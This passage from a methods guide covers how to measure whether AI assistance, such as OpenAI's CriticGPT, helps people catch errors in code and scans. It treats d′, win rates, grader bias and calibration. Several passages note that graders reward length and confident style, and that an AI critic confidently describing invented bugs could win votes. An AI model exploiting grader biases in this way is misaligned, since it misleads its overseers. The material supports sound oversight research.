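| Radiologist 2 | 79.2% → 80.8% | 36.7% → 18.3% | 1.15 → 1.77 | −0.24 → 0.02 |
| Radiologist 3 | 60.0% → 79.2% | 3.3% → 13.3% | 2.09 → 1.92 | 0.79 → 0.15 |

Average recall rose by 11 points, but average d′ stayed at about 1.8. With the boxes, the weakest reader discriminated better and the other two discriminated worse, and all three ended up close to the boxes' own rates of 80% and 20%. The experiment had only three readers, and all of them saw the boxes in their first session, so it cannot show how typical this is.

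Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people without AI help; their criteria were lower by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly. When the assistant offered evidence but no recommendation, the criterion was about the same as without AI help. Each person judged only ten puzzles in the test phase, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in d′.

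Assistance can also give a person two thresholds for flagging cases. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person with a warning system should rationally flag more readily when the system warns and less readily when it does not. A single criterion for the assisted arm averages the two thresholds, so researchers should also report results separately for cases the AI flagged and cases it did not.

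z is infinite when a reviewer catches every error (a rate of 1) or raises no false alarms (a rate of 0). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a common correction, which adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors. Six errors caught out of six then count as 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. The same correction applies to the false alarm rate.

### Equal variance and the ROC curve

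The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much among faulty cases as among sound ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) states this *equal-variance* assumption for its basic model. It can fail when some bugs are glaring and others subtle. Suppose suspicion in the constructed example varies 1.5 times as much among buggy changes as among sound ones. If unassisted reviewers lowered their threshold until they wrongly flagged 20% of sound changes, they would catch 62% of the bugs, rather than the 67% predicted under equal variance. The assisted reviewers' 65% would then be a small improvement in discrimination.

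If recall and the false alarm rate both rise with assistance, researchers can't tell from those two rates alone whether reviewers have become better at telling faulty cases from sound ones or just flag more readily. They can instead ask reviewers to grade their suspicion of each case, say from 1 to 5, and calculate both rates at every cut-off. Plotting recall against the false alarm rate for each arm gives its *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. If assistance only changes how readily people flag, both arms' points lie on the same curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

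AI help can increase the area under the ROC curve without helping reviewers catch many more errors at the cut-off they use. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, it raised the area for tumours up to 2 cm from 0.889 to 0.933. Recall for the same tumours rose from 92.1% to 94.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Brain scans with false AI findings

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how false AI findings affect reviewers. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, once with a commercial AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. The radiologists did not know this, and looked at the AI's marks before the original images.

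With the AI, recall across all nine readers rose from 88% to 97% and the false alarm rate stayed at 21%, but the effect differed by experience. The three least experienced readers' recall rose from 69% to 100%, but their false alarm rate also rose, from 19% to 34%. The rise in false alarms was not statistically significant by itself, but other measures are consistent with it. When these readers judged places the AI had wrongly marked, they rated them certainly healthy in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 with it. They recommended a follow-up scan for 9 of these findings without the AI and 21 with it. The three most experienced readers rated the same places certainly healthy in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

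Readers at every level were faster with the AI, by an average of 43 seconds a scan. Some false alarms may also have had little to do with misjudgement, since two radiologists said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up an AI finding they doubted.

With the correction for perfect scores, the least experienced readers' d′ rose from about 1.4 to about 2.6, so they became better at distinguishing aneurysms, not just more willing to flag them. But the researchers had chosen the other ten scans because the AI had found an aneurysm in each and made no false marks. The study therefore provides little evidence about aneurysms that the AI misses, and it probably overstates the gain in recall.

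### Code review with an imperfect and a perfect assistant

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, included an arm with a simulated perfect assistant, to see whether a better AI would solve the problems of an imperfect one. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, which were Python and Java versions of six projects. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were functional bugs. The 29 participants, nearly all working developers, completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three arms:

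- In the manual arm, they reviewed the code unaided.
- In the second arm, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or extend.
- In the third arm, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but presented it as automatic.

| | Manual | GPT-4 review | "Perfect" review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the review supplied | – | 42% on average | 100% |
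| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes (mean / median) | 42 / 37 | 56 / 42 | 57 / 50 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review reported about four more issues than manual reviewers, but no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra issues that manual reviewers found averaged 1.8, and those that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. The assistance thus added mostly minor remarks. The two developers' ratings often differed, but seldom by two points.

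Reviewers who were given GPT-4's review also focused more on the places it mentioned. On average, they kept 89% of the issues it listed and added fewer than five of their own, while manual reviewers found nearly eight. Some of that drop is natural, because reviewers don't need to repeat an issue that is already listed. But manual reviewers also commented on a wider range of lines and differed more from one another. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the person has finished reviewing.

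Neither kind of assistance saved time. Assisted reviews took longer on average, but the difference was not significant. Even with a correct list, reviewers had to read each comment and check it against the code. Assistance had no significant effect on confidence. The perfect review led reviewers to report nearly every planted issue, but they could do this by keeping its comments, so the result does not show that they would have noticed a wrong comment.

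The study is too small to show whether GPT-4 helped. The odds ratio for reporting a planted issue with a GPT-4 review, compared with no GPT-4 review, was 1.00 in its statistical model, with an interval from about 0.5 to 2. Every program contained planted issues and nobody judged whether each extra comment was valid, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate or d′ from the data.

GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model would probably find more than 42% of such issues. Recent experiments with human reviewers measure other outcomes. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners, who spent up to 60% longer looking at code labelled as AI-generated, although people had written all of it. The researchers planted faults but did not score whether participants found them. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes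 Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 125 people compare pairs of AI-written fixes and rate whether each one worked. They used the ratings to explain which fix people preferred and did not count the errors people caught. A later study, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), gives some support to the finding on time. It reports that reviews at Meta took longer when reviewers could see AI-written fixes, and that hiding the fixes until a reviewer opened them removed the delay.

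Plain recall counts every error equally, so studies with errors of mixed severity often weight them. Suppose 12 of the 60 bugs in the constructed example are serious and count five times as much as the other 48. Both arms catch 8 serious bugs, but the assisted arm catches 31 minor ones and the unassisted arm catches 22. Weighted recall is then 65.7% with assistance and 57.4% without, a gain of 8 points, compared with 15 points for plain recall. The gain depends on the weights, so researchers should fix them in advance and also report recall for serious errors separately, which here is 67% in both arms.

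### Where the list of errors comes from

Measuring recall requires a count of all the errors present. Researchers can get this count by planting errors, but the measured recall then depends on which errors they plant. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer caught every bug in a set of textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, but caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, depending on the program. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the AI systems found nearly all of them. The final set was harder, partly because Litvak had deleted important information from the papers. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions of this kind.

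Researchers can instead use natural errors that someone has already found, as McAleese and colleagues did for some of their tests of CriticGPT. These errors are realistic, but the list leaves out those that everyone missed, so recall may look too high. Valid findings that are missing from the list can also look like false alarms. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 code changes with comments from human reviewers. ChatGPT raised many issues that the human reviewers had not, and about 40% of those issues were meaningful.

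Researchers can estimate how many natural errors nobody has found by using *capture and recapture*, a method from ecology in which biologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose two reviewers work independently on the same program. One finds 12 bugs, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's bugs, and so presumably about half of all the bugs, which gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Since the two have found 16 between them, about 4 remain. The Chapman formula, a common refinement for small counts, estimates the total as (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, or 19.4 in this example, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two reviewers' counts and *m* is the overlap.

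The estimate fails if the reviewers' findings are not independent. Suppose a program has 20 bugs, and two reviewers who read the same AI critique find 14 and 13, with 11 in common. Together they have found only 16, but the formula estimates a total of 16.5, which implies that they missed almost nothing. A comparison using this method would therefore overstate the share of bugs that the assisted arm caught. If reviewers look for different kinds of fault, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. False alarms that only one reviewer raises also inflate it.

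Some errors are also harder for everyone to catch. If the eleven systems in Litvak's benchmark had missed errors independently, the chance of any one error escaping all of them would have been about 1 in 6,500, but all eleven missed 7 of the 100 errors. More elaborate models allow for differences in difficulty, but *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says they need at least four inspectors to give usable estimates. The estimates are also hard to check against the truth. Eick and colleagues introduced the method to software inspection using 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the real number of defects, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

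### When the reference labels are wrong

Cases labelled sound may contain errors too. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an experiment in which AI models had rejected many supposedly correct programs. The original study's files contained tests for one large group of programs but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. Farrag removed the cases with known problems and tested six newer models on the rest. When asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct. Farrag then examined the rejected programs and found real defects in many. With corrected labels, the false alarm rate was 5.9%, and the increase in false alarms from asking for an explanation and a fix, rather than a verdict alone, fell from 5.4 to 2.2 percentage points.

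The correction was somewhat one-sided because the closer search concentrated on programs that the models had rejected. It had little chance of finding defects in programs that all the models had accepted, and those defects would count as misses.

A few wrong labels can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 6 of the 60 changes labelled sound in the constructed example contain bugs that nobody planted, and the assisted reviewers flagged 5 of them while the unassisted reviewers flagged 1. Under the original labels, those 5 correct flags counted as false alarms. After relabelling, d′ is 1.25 without assistance and 1.56 with it, so the critique would have improved discrimination. Researchers should therefore examine disputed cases without knowing which arm flagged them, along with a random sample of the cases that nobody flagged.

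### When errors are rare

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In the experiment that drew attention to this, recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, found that rarity makes people much more reluctant to report a target (criterion *g* = −1.80, interval −2.14 to −1.46) but has no clear effect on d′ (*g* = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies reported larger shifts in the criterion, which suggests that publication bias has exaggerated the average shift.

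Some reluctance to flag bugs is rational if misses and false alarms are equally bad. Suppose reviewers with a d′ of 1.28 face bugs in 5% of changes and want as many correct verdicts as possible. They should then flag so rarely that they catch only about 5% of the bugs, according to the standard formula for the best threshold. A stricter threshold is a poor choice when a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

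The effect also appears in skilled work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, which kept cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so something besides a stricter criterion may have contributed to the extra misses in the clinic. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient depended on it.

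A study in which half the cases contain errors, like the constructed example, may therefore overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in ordinary work. Laboratory studies with rare errors can understate this number if participants learn after each case whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback strengthens the rarity effect, and reviewers of AI output seldom get it.

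Combining several people's verdicts does not always reduce errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling reduced most error rates. But in one task, where 10% of cases were positive, individual labellers missed more than half of the positives, and adding labellers did not reduce the misses. Planting extra errors to keep reviewers alert has also had limited success. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve recall beyond what a second screening achieved.

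The timing of AI help may matter more. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people searched mammograms for cancers, which were rare. Those who searched first and saw the computer's marks afterwards missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks from the start, without raising more false alarms.

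## Pairwise win rates

Researchers often ask graders which of two reviews is better when they have no list of the errors in each case, or when reviewers write comments instead of giving a verdict. The share of these comparisons that an arm wins is its *win rate*. In one of the best-known results on AI-assisted oversight, OpenAI reported in 2024 that people who reviewed code with its CriticGPT model had a win rate of about 60% against people without help.

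### How to calculate a win rate

1. Both arms review the same case, and each produces a written review.
2. The organisers hide which arm each review came from and show the two in random order.
3. A grader who wrote neither review picks the better one or declares a tie.
4. The organisers average the results, counting a win as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0.

Suppose a grader compares an assisted and an unassisted review of each of the 60 buggy changes in the constructed example, and judges them only on whether they caught the bug. In the paired version of the example, the assisted reviewer alone caught 12 bugs, the unassisted reviewer alone caught 3, and the other 45 comparisons are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the assisted arm's win rate is (12 + 45/2)/60, or 57.5%. Recall differs by 15 points here, and with this kind of grader the win rate is always 50% plus half the difference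 in recall.

Real graders also respond to how long, clear and confident a review is. Suppose the grader settles the 45 ties by choosing the longer review, and the assisted review is longer in 30 of them. The win rate rises to (12 + 30)/60, or 70%, although the reviewers caught the same bugs as before. If the two arms had caught the same bugs and the assisted review were longer in 36 of the 60 cases, the win rate would be 60%. A 60% win rate can therefore occur with a 20-point gain in recall or with no gain.

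Each vote also counts the same, whether the better review caught a security hole or corrected a variable name. A tie between two useless reviews counts the same as a tie between two excellent ones. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second problem using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two anonymous models' answers. Voters there can choose "both bad" as well as an ordinary tie, and the paper uses the "both bad" votes to estimate how good each model is in absolute terms.

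### Bradley–Terry and Elo scores

A study with four arms has six possible pairings, so researchers usually condense the votes into one score per arm. The standard method is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Each arm has a strength ξ, and the probability that arm A beats arm B is

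P(A beats B) = e^(ξ_A) / (e^(ξ_A) + e^(ξ_B))

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. *Elo scores*, which come from chess, put the same model on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The original Elo system gives recent games more weight, while Bradley–Terry weights all comparisons equally (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking*). The "Elo scores" in AI papers often come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes at once, as in the CriticGPT study.

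The model assumes a strong form of *transitivity*. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 in each case, so the odds of A beating C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%. The model can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) tested this on sets of three AI models in which the first won most of its comparisons with the second, and the second won most of its comparisons with the third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept all three in that order in 77% of the sets in one collection of votes and 57% in another. Some of the failures may be due to noise from pairs with few votes.

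A single strength for each arm also implies that its advantage over another arm is the same on every case. Frick and colleagues trained a model on up to 1.5 million votes to estimate separate strengths for each question. A single set of strengths predicted new votes better than random guessing, and using separate strengths for each question added a further improvement several times as large.

When these assumptions fail, an arm's score can depend on which other arms are in the study. Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of a carefully chosen rival to Chatbot Arena data, which raised one model from 19th place to 4th. A win rate calculated directly from two arms doesn't depend on the other arms.

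### How OpenAI tested CriticGPT

CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code, quoting passages and commenting on each. McAleese and colleagues tested it with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors planted bugs, wrote critiques and graded them.

Contractors planted bugs by editing ChatGPT's code, then described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They were also asked to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. A second set of cases contained natural bugs, which an earlier rater had noticed in ChatGPT's answers. These bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to find.

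Graders saw four critiques of the same code at once, without knowing who or what had written them, along with a description of the known bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- whether it pointed out the known bug, a measure that McAleese and colleagues call *critique-bug inclusion*
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem (*comprehensiveness*)
- whether it contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem
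- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, compared with the other three

On each question, the higher-rated of the two critiques won. No contractor graded their own critique in these tests, a sensible precaution because contractors had tended to overrate their own work during training.

In the assisted arm, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

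OpenAI had also trained CriticGPT with RLHF on contractors' ratings. If contractors overrated some quality, such as a confident tone, training would have encouraged that quality and the win rate would have overstated the improvement.

### What the CriticGPT study found

On planted bugs, graders preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did. The paper gives exact win rates only for natural bugs. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

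| Natural bugs | Win rate of the first named | Published 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% | 91 |
| People with CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% | 73 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% | 90 |

Even the wider 95% intervals exclude 50%, so graders did prefer the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones.

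The paper's summary table leaves out the comparison between CriticGPT alone and people with CriticGPT, which would show whether the people added anything. In the Bradley–Terry model, CriticGPT scored 91 points above unassisted people and assisted people scored 73 points above them, so CriticGPT should lead assisted people by about 18 points, an estimated win rate of about 53%. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for that win rate would run from about 46% to 59%. There is no sign in these figures that people improved on CriticGPT's critiques overall, but a modest improvement is still possible.

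The same calculation puts ordinary ChatGPT level with unassisted people on natural bugs, although graders clearly preferred ChatGPT's critiques on planted ones.

The separate ratings show a benefit that is not visible in the overall win rate. People with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone, and their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They included fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though more than unassisted people. OpenAI also varied CriticGPT's thoroughness by generating 28 candidate critiques for each case and changing how much the selection favoured those with more comments. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more problems. Assisted people had a better trade-off between catching bugs and inventing problems than CriticGPT at any of the settings tried.

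OpenAI presented the result more strongly to the public. *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) opens with the claim that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Further down, it specifies that a second contractor preferred the assisted critique more than 60% of the time.

In their paper's most direct test of whether AI help improves people's verdicts, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, with an AI critique of each. One solution had passed the official tests and the other had failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The critic was an early version, and the test was hard for it because the researchers had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool people.

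Another experiment looked more favourable. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. But the 6% comes from a separate check that wasn't limited to answers with reported problems, so some of the difference may reflect which answers CriticGPT picked out rather than how much its critiques helped people find faults.

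### How the mix of cases changes the result

CriticGPT's win rate against people was about 63% on natural bugs, an Elo lead of 91 points, and over 80% on planted bugs, a lead of more than 240 points. Pooling equal numbers of each would have given a win rate of at least 71%, which is not accurate for either type of bug.

The gap has several possible causes. CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs, which were also harder for people to find. A person had already caught the natural bugs, which favours people.

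Neither set included code without a known bug, where a critic has less to find and more opportunity to invent faults. In the constructed example, assisted reviewers raised false alarms on 20% of the 60 sound changes and unassisted reviewers on 10%. A grader who knew the right verdicts would therefore give the assisted arm a win rate of 45% on sound changes, compared with 57.5% on buggy ones. With equal numbers of each, the assisted arm would win 51% of comparisons. If only 5% of changes had bugs, it would win 46%, less than the unassisted arm.

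### Length, style and hidden errors

The effect of length is easiest to see when an AI model does the grading. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had one GPT-4 model compare a second GPT-4 model's answers with the second model's own standard answers. The second model's win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

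Human votes are also related to style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on a French website similar to Chatbot Arena. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently linked with winning, after controlling for other measured features of the answers. These are correlations, and the one with bold text could arise because better models use more of it.

The greater danger for oversight is that graders miss errors that are hard to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of online workers rate the overall quality of AI-written texts and another group mark specific errors. Refusals to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In a second experiment, the researchers asked the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error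 themselves. Online workers overlooked factual errors, especially in assertive texts. An AI critic that confidently describes an invented bug could win votes in the same way.

Using expert graders may not solve this problem. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians compared AI answers to medical questions and also rated them for harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model received failing marks for harmlessness in 18% of ratings, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, which came second to last in preference. The models did not all answer the same questions, so we can't use these figures to rank their safety. But the clinicians rated both answers in each comparison, and surface features predicted their choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. "Surface" is a loose term here, since it included how complete the clinicians thought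 an answer was, which can matter to patients.

### When graders disagree

McAleese and colleagues found that two contractors often disagreed about which critique of an ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT answer was better. They agreed significantly more when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it. Among the separate questions, they agreed most on whether a critique had pointed out the known bug.

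Random disagreement among graders pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose one critique in each pair is truly better and each grader independently picks it 70% of the time. Two graders then agree in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of comparisons. An arm whose critiques were better in every case would win only 70% of votes, and an arm with a 60% win rate would have the better critique in 75% of cases. Two studies with different graders can therefore report different win rates for the same improvement. Taking the majority vote of three such graders would raise the chance of picking the better critique from 70% to 78%.

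This calculation assumes that graders disagree only because of random error. If some graders care most about missed bugs and others about false alarms, there may be no single better critique, and a majority vote only shows which preference is more common. Graders can also agree and be wrong, since they can share a bias toward confident writing.

### Making win rates more informative

*Length control* estimates what the win rate would be if both outputs were equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression in which the log-odds of winning are the sum of three terms, for the model's quality, the difference in length and the difficulty of the question. They then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. With this correction, the estimated win rates of the concise and detailed versions of the GPT-4 model were 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer together than before. Arena,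 which runs Chatbot Arena, made a similar correction to human votes by adding length, headers, bold text and lists to its Bradley–Terry regression. It later added emoji and emotional tone in *Sentiment Control*.

Adjusting win rates for length can hide real differences in how many errors reviewers find. A review that reports three real bugs will usually be longer than one that reports one. McAleese and colleagues thought contractors caught fewer bugs than the models mainly because the contractors wrote fewer comments. Adjusting for length would remove part of that difference along with the effect of any padding, so researchers should report the win rate with and without the adjustment.

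Asking about each quality separately helps show why raters prefer one output to another. Elhassan and colleagues suggest reporting safety failure rates directly, alongside preferences. Developers of later code reviewers have also begun to measure specific qualities. For OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers judged whether each review comment was correct and whether it was important. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical use, and that its successor has lower recall but raises fewer false alarms. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the successor's comments.

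Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, because an engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. The share of code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the tool. None of these three reports gives a win rate for code review or compares reviewers with and without the tool, so they can't update the CriticGPT result.

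Known errors give graders something definite to check. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) compared AI reviews of 350 code changes with the issues that human reviewers had raised. Given only the changed lines, eight models found 15% to 31% of these issues. This doesn't show that the models were worse reviewers than people, because the human reviewers would score 100% on a list of issues they had raised themselves. Using such a list to compare assisted and unassisted people would be fairer if neither group had helped write it.

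A confidence interval for a win rate should account for how much the rate could vary with different cases and different graders. In a *bootstrap*, researchers draw a random sample of the study's cases, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and do the same with its graders. They recalculate the win rate, repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual votes usually makes the interval too narrow, because votes on the same case or by the same grader tend to be alike. McAleese and colleagues used a bootstrap but do not say what they resampled, so their intervals may be too narrow. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes a further check for rankings, in which researchers remove the few most influential votes and see whether the order changes.

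### When preference is the right measure

Preferences work best when graders can see most of what matters but would struggle to list it in advance. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers assessed the results. When the lawyers chose between two pieces of work, their choices matched the intended order of quality 67% of the time. When they scored each piece against a detailed checklist, their scores matched it 54% of the time. Choosing also took less than half as long. The lawyers may have picked up on other effects of the prompts, such as differences in length, but the result suggests that a checklist can miss qualities that experts recognise.

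A lawyer can assess a legal memo's clarity and judgement by reading it, but comparing two code reviews does not show a grader the bugs that both missed. Win rates are therefore a reasonable way to choose between two styles of critique, or to find out which one reviewers prefer to use. To find out whether assistance helps people catch errors, researchers should score the reviewers' verdicts against reference labels.

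## Confidence and calibration

Recall and win rates don't measure how confident reviewers are in their verdicts. A team may use that confidence to decide what happens next, for example by accepting any verdict given with at least 90% confidence and sending the rest to a second reviewer. The second reviewer might then catch an error made with low confidence, but would never see one made with high confidence. Assistance that makes reviewers more confident can therefore do harm even when it also makes them right more often.

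### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Reviewers have good *calibration* if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a reviewer who is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated but only moderately accurate.

A reviewer can also be well calibrated without knowing which of their verdicts are more likely to be wrong. The reviewer who always says "70%" gives no clue about which cases to recheck. Another reviewer might say "99%" about half the cases and be right on 85% of them, and say "90%" about the rest and be right on 55%. This reviewer is badly overconfident, but a team could still use the ratings to choose what to recheck.

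### Brier and log scores

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who is 80% sure of a verdict scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Always saying "50%" gives a score of 0.25.

Some papers add up the squared differences for both possible answers, which doubles every score and puts chance at 0.5. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) calls the smaller version the "half-Brier score". Readers need to know which version a paper uses, because the scores of 0.376 and 0.329 that Recchia and colleagues reported would be better than chance on the doubled version but worse than chance on the half-Brier version.

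According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Group the judgments by stated probability, and let *f* be the probability stated in a group, *o* the share of that group in which the event happened, and *ō* the share in which it happened overall. Then

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)² − average of (*o* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

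where each average runs over all judgments.

- The *calibration term*, (*f* − *o*)², is zero for a perfectly calibrated reviewer. Many papers call it "reliability", although a higher value is worse.
- The *resolution term*, (*o* − *ō*)², is large when the reviewer's probabilities separate cases with different outcomes.
- The *uncertainty term*, *ō*(1 − *ō*), depends only on how common the event is.

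*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which the groups differed in calibration but not clearly in accuracy. Three hundred novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in an image was of a type associated with cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy warranted. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly near certain, and a third saw only the AI's answers. The calibration term improved only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, from about 0.06 to 0.04. Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group, with no clear difference between them.

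Half the cells were of the cancerous type, so the uncertainty term was 0.25. Before practice, the group that would see the cautious probabilities had a calibration term of 0.063 and a resolution term of 0.058, which implies a Brier score of about 0.255. They classified 70% of the cells correctly, but their Brier score was slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering "50%".

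The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the reviewer gave to the right answer. With base-2 logarithms, always saying "50%" scores −1, and scores closer to zero are better. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A reviewer who is 99% sure and wrong scores −6.6, while the Brier penalty for the same mistake is 0.98, not much more than the 0.81 for being 90% sure and wrong.

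Both are *proper scoring rules*, so people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a reviewer believes a verdict has a 70% chance of being right and reports a probability *q*. The expected Brier penalty is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is 0.21 if the reviewer reports 70%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.30 at 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so reviewers would score better by exaggerating. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that all strictly proper scores split into calibration and resolution in a similar way.

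### An example with higher accuracy and more confident errors

Suppose the organisers in the constructed example try a different critic, which raises correct verdicts from 84 to 90 out of 120 (70% to 75%). Reviewers state their confidence in each verdict as 60%, 75% or 90%.

| Stated confidence | Unassisted: verdicts (errors) | Assisted: verdicts (errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 (24) | 10 (4) |
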